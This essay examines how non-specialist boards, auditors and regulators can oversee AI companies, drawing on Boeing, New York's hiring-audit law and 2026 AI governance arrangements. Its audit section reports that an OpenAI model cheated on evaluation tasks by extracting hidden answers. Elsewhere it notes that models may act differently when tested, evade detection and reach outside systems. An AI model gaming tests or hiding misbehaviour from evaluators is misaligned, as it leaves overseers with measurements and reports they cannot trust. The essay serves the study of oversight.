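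Pooled reporting would tell the public much more about AI than a vote on a data centre, but it would not give them the power to stop anything. A law could add that power. For example, once reports passed an agreed level, it could require the company to investigate and reply within 30 days or suspend the feature. Voters and legislators could set that level without knowing how the model works, but they would have to set it before the reports came in. Somebody with access to the company's records would also have to check its reply.

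## Can a board govern what only its managers understand?

A bank director, unlike a voter, can demand a company's records, but only those she knows or suspects exist. If the safety team left a worrying result out of its report, she will probably never hear of it. If she learns only what managers choose to tell her, it is doubtful that she oversees them at all.

Much of the law on this question comes from Delaware, where about two thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated. Its courts have spent thirty years deciding how hard directors must try to find out what is happening in their companies.

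### What Delaware law asks of directors

In 1995 Caremark, a health care company, pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors who sent it patients. It paid about $250 million in fines and repayments, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the practice. When Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement the next year, he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about such problems reaches them. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

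Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can breach the duty by never trying to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which roughly means the directors knew they were not doing their job, so a board that made an honest attempt but did it badly is not liable.

For years hardly any of these claims survived a motion to dismiss, but one did in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. Managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. No committee was responsible for it, and no rule required managers to report on it to the board. Blue Bell pointed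 out that it had followed government food regulations and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court said this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream and the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

The law is more lenient about technical knowledge. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company, or someone acting for it, must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. The bank director may therefore trust the safety team's chemistry without checking it. But section 141(e) does not protect her if she received no report, or if she has good reason to think the report is false.

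These rules fit the view that a board can exercise control by checking and refusing. A banker on the board can put safety on every meeting's agenda, require someone to report on it even when the news is bad, and follow up on warnings.

The duty is weaker where there is little regulation. In 2009 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages. The alleged warnings were about a bad investment, not lawbreaking. Ice cream and aircraft makers work under detailed safety rules, but a company could release a dangerous AI model without breaking any law. This gap is shrinking because some American states now require AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents.

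### What Boeing's directors knew

In 2011 Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an update of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Airbus was already selling a rival with more efficient engines, and Boeing wanted to catch up quickly. The MAX's new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought it.

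On 29 October 2018, Boeing's MCAS flight-control software repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX from Jakarta until it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Many pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, using internal documents that Delaware law had allowed them to inspect, and the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) gives the fullest account of what the board knew. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. Neither the managers' own safety review body nor the channels for employees' complaints were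 linked to the board. Directors heard about safety when managers chose to mention it, and most of what they heard about the MAX concerned production schedules and costs.

This changed little after the first crash. About two weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had kept information about MCAS from pilots. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. They held their first call about the crash on 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the board decided to postpone any internal investigation until the official ones had finished.

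Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the shareholders had plausibly alleged breaches of both branches of the Caremark duty. They alleged that the board had no system for monitoring safety, and that it treated the Lion Air crash as a public relations problem when it should have investigated. The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and no trial tested them. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

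### The Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, as the directors could have replied, but Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work. The FAA lets approved manufacturers appoint staff to check designs on its behalf, partly because it could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this programme. It paid their salaries and decided their promotions, while an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

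A US House committee investigated the arrangement and reported in 2020 that one of these employees had asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could wrongly activate MCAS. Boeing kept the design, and that failure later caused both crashes. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

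The FAA also lacked information. Boeing had extended MCAS to work at low speeds and to move the tail much further than originally designed, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know how much it had changed. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

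The board relied on managers and the FAA, and the FAA relied largely on people who worked for the same managers, so the three apparent layers of checking were hardly independent.

### How much of it was ignorance?

Ignorance of engineering caused little of the board's failure. Muilenburg was an aerospace engineer. David Calhoun, the lead director, had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. The rest of the board could also have understood the flaw if somebody had explained it. They did not need engineering training to see the danger of software that the pilots did not know about and that could force an aircraft's nose down because one sensor was broken.

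Better reporting lines might not have prevented the first crash, though. Boeing's engineers had considered a false activation of MCAS and judged the risk acceptable because they assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. A safety committee that asked about the MAX in 2017 would probably have heard that it met every requirement. To learn more, a director would have had to find the employee who had asked about the sensor, or hire someone independent to look for that kind of fault.

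In the 132 days between the crashes, the directors no longer needed to discover the problem themselves, because newspapers had described it. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A lay director could weigh such an estimate as well as an engineer could, but the board does not seem to have asked anyone for one.

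So missing reporting lines explain much of what the board did wrong after the first crash, but only part of what it did wrong before. The directors also bear some blame for not wanting to know, since they could have made the November call compulsory.

Boeing's later history suggests that reporting lines are not enough either. In 2019 the board created a permanent safety committee. David Joyce, another former head of General Electric's aviation business, later joined the board and came to chair the committee. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing and that the factory had no record of the work that involved removing them. A safety committee can't learn about such work from the factory's records, but it can ask how often work goes unrecorded.

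### Appointing experts

The Boeing settlement also required the company to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Adding such a director is a common remedy after a disaster, and there is some evidence from banks about its effects.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, compared American banks around the 2007–2008 financial crisis by how much financial expertise their independent directors had (those who did not also work for the bank). Banks with more experts had taken more risk before the crisis, whether measured from balance sheets or market prices. This is the opposite of what we would expect if boards let banks take reckless risks out of ignorance. Banks with more experts also performed slightly better before the crisis and considerably worse during it. A 2010 draft, *Do Independence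 and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?*, found that expertise went with larger falls in market value relative to assets and with lower stock returns during the crisis. This relationship was stronger at larger banks.

The researchers did not assign directors to banks at random, so other explanations are possible. A bank that planned to take more risk might have recruited people who understood complicated investments. A powerful chief executive might also have picked experts who would approve whatever he wanted, but Minton and colleagues say this does not account for their results. They think the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. On this reading, the experts understood the risks and served the shareholders who had elected them. Shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, while deposit insurers and taxpayers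 bear part of the loss when it fails.

Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) found a similar pattern in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, a German study of 200 regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. They suspected a different cause, overconfidence among entrepreneurs on the boards.

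Expertise seems more useful when the expert's job is to check something specific. In 2005 the accounting researchers Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu found that share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts to their audit committees, but not when they appointed other kinds of financial experts. The price rises reflect what investors expected, which may not be what happened. Still, an accountant on an audit committee has a standard to check against, while a banker deciding how much risk to take does not.

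The other directors may also stop asking questions once an expert joins them. Suppose each ordinary director has a 10% chance of noticing a problem in a safety report, and an expert has a 60% chance. If nine ordinary directors read the report independently, at least one of them will notice the problem about 61% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>). If an expert replaces one of them, the figure rises to about 83% (1 − 0.4 × 0.9<sup>8</sup>). But if the other eight then leave the report to the expert, it falls to 60%, slightly worse than with no expert. The percentages are invented, and directors rarely read anything independently, but the example shows how a board could lose most of the benefit of its expert. The chair could reduce this danger by collecting everyone's questions before the expert speaks.

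Boards without relevant experts can fail badly too. The blood-testing company Theranos, whose machines did not work as it claimed, had a board full of former statesmen and military commanders. One of them was the former secretary of state George Shultz, whose grandson Tyler worked in the laboratory and told him in 2014 that something was wrong. Shultz believed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, instead. He had the information that Boeing's directors lacked, and a director who knew something about laboratories might have taken it more seriously. But even without knowing any chemistry, Shultz could have asked an independent laboratory to run the same blood samples and compare the results.

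### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

In November 2023 a charity controlled OpenAI, and the charity's board had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. A lack of technical knowledge was not the board's main problem, because its six members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, one of the most respected researchers in the field.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman. They said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had made it harder for them to do their job. As examples, Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

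The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they gave the public and the staff very little evidence to justify doing so. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

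A law firm later reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found a breakdown in trust but no concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner's account and the summary differ in emphasis, and the firm's full report is not public.

On either account, the directors thought they weren't getting reliable information. They responded by using their strongest power, replacing the person in charge, and discovered that it depended on people who did not have to obey them. A board can probably use narrower powers more easily. If the directors had demanded a document or delayed a product by a month, 700 people would probably not have threatened to resign.

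### A committee that can stop a release, and a trust that cannot

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company in which it initially held about 26% of the shares. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, a power that few other board committees have. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated these terms before allowing the reorganisation. When considering safety, the company's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' profits. The committee's chair at the time was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He sat on the Foundation's board but was only an observer on the company's, which gave him some independence from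 the people who had to worry about revenue. Another member was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency.

The committee still needs to hear about problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A Delaware judge would want to know whether anyone had to pass those warnings to the committee.

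Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead lets outsiders elect some of its directors through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of shares, and the number of directors it can elect rises in stages to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They have appointed Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

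The trustees are mostly non-specialists. The first five, in 2023, included the heads of two global health charities and only one AI researcher, Paul Christiano, who left in 2024. By early 2026 the trustees included Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

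The trustees do not need to understand a neural network to judge whether a director asks hard questions, but they cannot stop a release themselves. They could replace directors who approved a dangerous one, but this takes time and may happen only after the damage. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic designed this as a safeguard in case the Trust did not work, and critics have complained that the company did not publish the exact thresholds. After what happened at OpenAI, it is hard to know how the Trust would fare in a serious fight with Anthropic's staff and investors.

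### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached other organisations' computers during tests. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump*, from Hindustan Times, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

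The Accord has four layers, which Business Standard describes in detail:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, during training and after release. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
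4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The fourth layer would give each company a committee responsible for safety and people required to report to it, both of which Boeing and Blue Bell lacked. At least in principle, the auditor's report would also reach directors without passing through the managers it criticised.

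But the four layers do not include a power to stop a release. A committee might argue that it cannot ensure a fix if the company may release the model in the meantime, and the company could reply that it will fix the problem after release. A board can settle this by giving the committee an explicit veto, because under Delaware law it may delegate most of its powers to a committee. OpenAI's safety committee already has this power, but it came from the attorneys general, not the Accord.

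The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Crowell & Moring, an American law firm, notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the Accord does not call for immediate legislation and says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. The firm warns that this could cause antitrust trouble, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

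In early December the board committees still seemed to be mostly plans. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, but only that each "will aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance with the Accord. None of the six companies appears to have named members to a committee created for this purpose.

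Nvidia announced a new board committee on 17 November, but it oversees national security policy, export controls and trade risk, and has no stated role in the safety of AI models. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026) names its members as Suzanne Nora Johnson, Stephen C. Neal and John O. Dabiri. Johnson is a former banker, Neal a lawyer and Dabiri an engineer who studies fluids, so a similar group overseeing AI models would also consist mostly of non-specialists.

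| Body | What it can do | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Review safety and require changes | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove directors | Only by changing the board |
| Board committees under the Accord | Oversee controls, receive reports, ensure fixes | Only if the company gives them that power |
| Nvidia's national security committee | Oversee security policy and export compliance | No stated power over models |

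The committees may matter more than a voluntary agreement suggests. Once an auditor's warning is in a committee's files, the members can no longer claim ignorance, and shareholders may be able to obtain the file. At a Delaware company, a broken promise to the White House could then be evidence of bad faith, particularly if the danger also involved breaking a state law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the auditor to write down as little as possible. SpaceX, which attended the December meeting as Musk's company, is incorporated in Texas, so Delaware's rules do not govern its directors.

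Independence will be hard to achieve where one person controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so if a board committee refused to approve a model, he could replace its members.

If the companies hire their auditors by the end of December and the committees first meet in January, managers will probably have chosen their own auditors. For financial audits, American law gives that choice to a public company's audit committee, because an auditor who depends on managers for the contract has a reason to please them. The bank director could ask for the same rule without knowing anything about AI.

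## Can regulators and auditors check what specialists do not fully understand?

A non-specialist overseer can rely on an expert's understanding of a technology only if the expert has that understanding. A mayor who knows nothing about engineering can ask an engineer whether a new bridge is safe to open, and the engineer can calculate the load on each beam and explain to another engineer why the bridge will stand. Nobody can do the same for a large AI model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a training process set automatically, and the people who ran that process cannot read those numbers the way an engineer reads a blueprint.

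Regulators have approved drugs that nobody fully understood. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without knowing exactly how they work, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970 because trials showed how it affected patients, although researchers still argue about its mechanism. Those results still apply to the pills that pharmacies sell because the drug is the same, whereas a company may change its AI model every few weeks, and customers may use it for tasks that no tester considered.

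### What an audit can examine

An AI audit can check whether a company followed its own procedures, whether its public claims match its evidence, or how its model behaves in tests. A director who hears that a model "passed an audit" should ask which of these the auditor checked, because she can judge some of them much better than others:

| What the auditor checks | What a non-specialist can judge unaided | Where she needs help |
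|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Whether dates, signatures and versions fit the rules | Whether the rules are any good |
| Public claims | Whether the figures match the company's records | Whether the records support so broad a claim |
| Behaviour in tests | Whether the testers fixed the pass mark in advance | Whether the test measures the danger |

Suppose the company behind the bank director's ninety-page report tells customers that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests. She can check that figure against the results file, but she can't tell whether the test requests resemble the ones a determined criminal would make. A chemist could help her judge that. Even the engineers who built the safeguards, though, may not know why the other 1% got through.

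An audit can also be right about one product but misleading about the company as a whole, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor may test the public chatbot while the company's staff use a riskier model internally, or the company may loosen a filter after the audit. The public service may be secure while the model is easy to steal from the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The director can help without any training by asking for a list of every model the company runs and finding out which ones the auditor did not see.

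### What the auditor gets to see

What an auditor can find depends on her access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

- With black-box access, the auditor sends queries to the model and reads its answers.
- With grey-box access, she also sees some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
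- With white-box access, she sees everything inside the model. She can also train it further, to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that it does not normally show.
- With outside-the-box access, she sees records about the model, such as its training data, source code and the company's own test results.

At the time, outside audits of leading private models relied mainly on queries, which Casper and colleagues thought was inadequate. One reason is that nobody can try every possible query. A fault might appear only when a request contains one particular sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>20</sup> such sequences, so an auditor who tried a million at random would have about one chance in 100 trillion of finding the fault. If somebody planted the fault through the training data, an auditor who could search that data would have a much better chance.

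If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, an auditor also can't tell from queries alone whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The company could remove such a filter at any time. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on queries. They argue that an audit needs at least query access, because queries give concrete evidence about the actual system. An auditor can repeat them easily and does not need a theory of how the model works. Stronger access also carries risks, such as leaks of trade secrets. The two positions are compatible, because a query is good evidence of how the system responds to that query, but an auditor needs other access to learn about the queries she did not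 try. White-box access gives specialists better ways to search for faults, but it does not yet let them understand a model the way an engineer understands a bridge.

Brundage and colleagues turn these differences into four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | Status when proposed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | A few early examples |
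| 2 | Months | Some internal access, extensive records, staff interviews | Possible in 2026 with investment |
| 3 | Several years | Full access and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Continuous | Enough to detect active attempts to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

At the lower two levels, an auditor may catch honest mistakes but is unlikely to catch deliberate deception. Every audit possible when the paper was written therefore relied on the company being fairly honest. A director who understands none of the tests can still ask which level an audit reached, and so learn how much she is still taking on trust.

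Most outside evaluators had not reached even the first level. In December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most had the same access as ordinary users, and companies sometimes published results without naming the evaluators. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they stand to gain from more auditing, but they are also quite critical of their own field.

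### One model, three scores

Even an auditor with good access has to decide how to score what she finds. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could query the finished model and a "railfree" version, and could read the raw chain of thought, the text the model produces while working through a problem.

METR wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. A model usually succeeds less often on longer tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is the time a person would need, not how long the model can run.

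GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
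| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, even when the model's behavior is the same. Suppose a model attempts four tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves one honestly, cheats on two and fails one. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 25%, and its time horizon could be below 20 hours. If the testers leave out the tasks where it cheated, it has solved one of two, or 50%, and its time horizon could be exactly 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 75%, and the time horizon could be above 20 hours.

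The bank director could question this choice as well as anyone. If she wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job, she should count cheating as failure, because a customer who orders a working program has no use for stolen answers. If she wants to know how much trouble the model could cause, she should not dismiss the cheating, because breaking into hidden files is a worrying skill. But counting it as success would not measure that skill, because it would credit the model with a long programming task that it had avoided doing. She might reasonably ask for all three figures and a separate description of the cheating, which is roughly what METR published.

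She could not question the test itself in the same way, because she would have to know whether the tasks resemble real programming, whether METR fitted the right kind of curve to the results, and how much cheating it missed. Any missed cheating would count as success under all three rules. METR also thinks the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and only a specialist could say how much it mattered here.

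METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Readers can understand that warning without technical knowledge, and it may be more useful to them than the time horizon.

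Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Overseers of AI also need evidence from ordinary use, but AI companies hold most of it. An AI model might also learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had done.

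A clean safety evaluation of an AI model is hard to interpret because the model may have learned to avoid detection. For this reason, METR said it could become more worried about a future model that misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. It found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. Most non-specialists would take a clean report as good news. They would need a specialist to explain why it might not be, and the specialist could not determine whether it was without deep access to the company's internal systems.

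### An audit law in practice

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects job applicants. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The main calculation is simple. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the result, but not to reach 0.8 or any other figure.

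New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish bias audits and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for these audits and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if the software replaces or "substantially" assists a human decision, and employers judge this for themselves. Two companies could use the same software and reach opposite conclusions. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

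The published audits were often hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 of them, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 50 women applied without stating their sex. If the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or about 27%, and their impact ratio would be about 0.53. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%, which is higher than the men's. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases, so a reader could not tell whether women were at a large disadvantage or none.

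Where employers said how much data was missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that this case is unlikely, and the share falls to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. Some audits had more basic problems. At least one used scores from a random number generator instead of real applicants' scores, so it could not have shown how the software treated people.

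The two studies' findings about the published results may be compatible, because each audit contains many ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, and they also report that 96% of the 386 ratios in the earlier study were above 0.8. The remaining 4% is about 15 ratios, or roughly one for each of the 13 different reports in that study.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. This fire-alarm oversight suited the problem badly, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software rejected her or how it treated anyone else. The state comptroller audited the department's enforcement and reported in December 2025. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals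 increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department did not use its own workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have done both. All 32 companies had already published audits, so the review could not have found an employer that was withholding one.

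The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak because most test complaints never reached the department. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement, though DLA Piper gives the same main figures. The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner and more money, staff and technical skill.

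Local Law 144 failed mainly because it let employers decide whether it applied to them, the audits lacked data, and the city hardly checked for violations. The difficulty of understanding AI had little to do with it, since any official can do the division the audits require. Non-specialists could fix much of this without learning computer science. But frontier models are far harder to test than hiring software, so the law's failure is a discouraging sign for audit laws that would cover them.

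### What officials can demand

The European Union has the strongest of the newer powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers and fine those that refuse. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

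A Commission official without technical training can ask for a missing test record and see whether it arrives. She would need specialists' help to justify a recall, and the Act provides a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to dangers. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission may have to recall one that millions of people already use.

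American states have concentrated on audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of the largest developers, in addition to the safety plans and incident reports that other states require. An official can ask why a company broke its own plan even if the official could not write a better one. Such an audit requirement gives the state evidence but no say over each release.

California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. SB 813, from the same year, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. The bill's original version would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over harm. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made it harder for people harmed by a carelessly certified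 model to get compensation.

Federal law may limit what states can do. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a draft bill, made public in June 2026, that would stop states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. If it passed, courts would have to decide whether auditing a developer's safety practices counts as regulating development.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gives federal officials early access to some AI models, but only if the developer agrees. According to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the government would design classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days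 before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval, so officials who objected to a model could warn the developer but could not use the order to stop its release.

In *Trump killed his own AI order*, O'Brien (2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who welcomed the voluntary approach but thought that giving the NSA director so much discretion could be used against companies in dispute with the government. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to publish the framework for these reviews. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to see its standards and how it would operate. They also feared that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

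The order creates no power to deny the public access, so the letter somewhat overstates the government's position when it suggests that the framework contains one. But the demand for publication is reasonable. Congress can't judge whether the tests are adequate if it doesn't know what they are meant to measure, and officials could publish the standards without the questions.

The government has more power as a customer. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 6 June that requires testing of AI systems for national security and lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. A purchasing officer can refuse to buy a system if its maker will not show her the test results. But the government can also use this power for other ends. Klare reports that the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply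 chain risk" after the company tried to limit military uses of its model.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is there weekly might see the discarded test runs that never reach the bank director, and could examine the internal systems that METR says ordinary pre-release testing does not cover.

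Embedding evaluators in AI companies has a good precedent and a bad one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Boeing's certification staff also worked on site, but Boeing paid and promoted them. Embedded evaluators will need an employer other than the AI company and the right to report problems without the company's approval. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can also ask them to leave.

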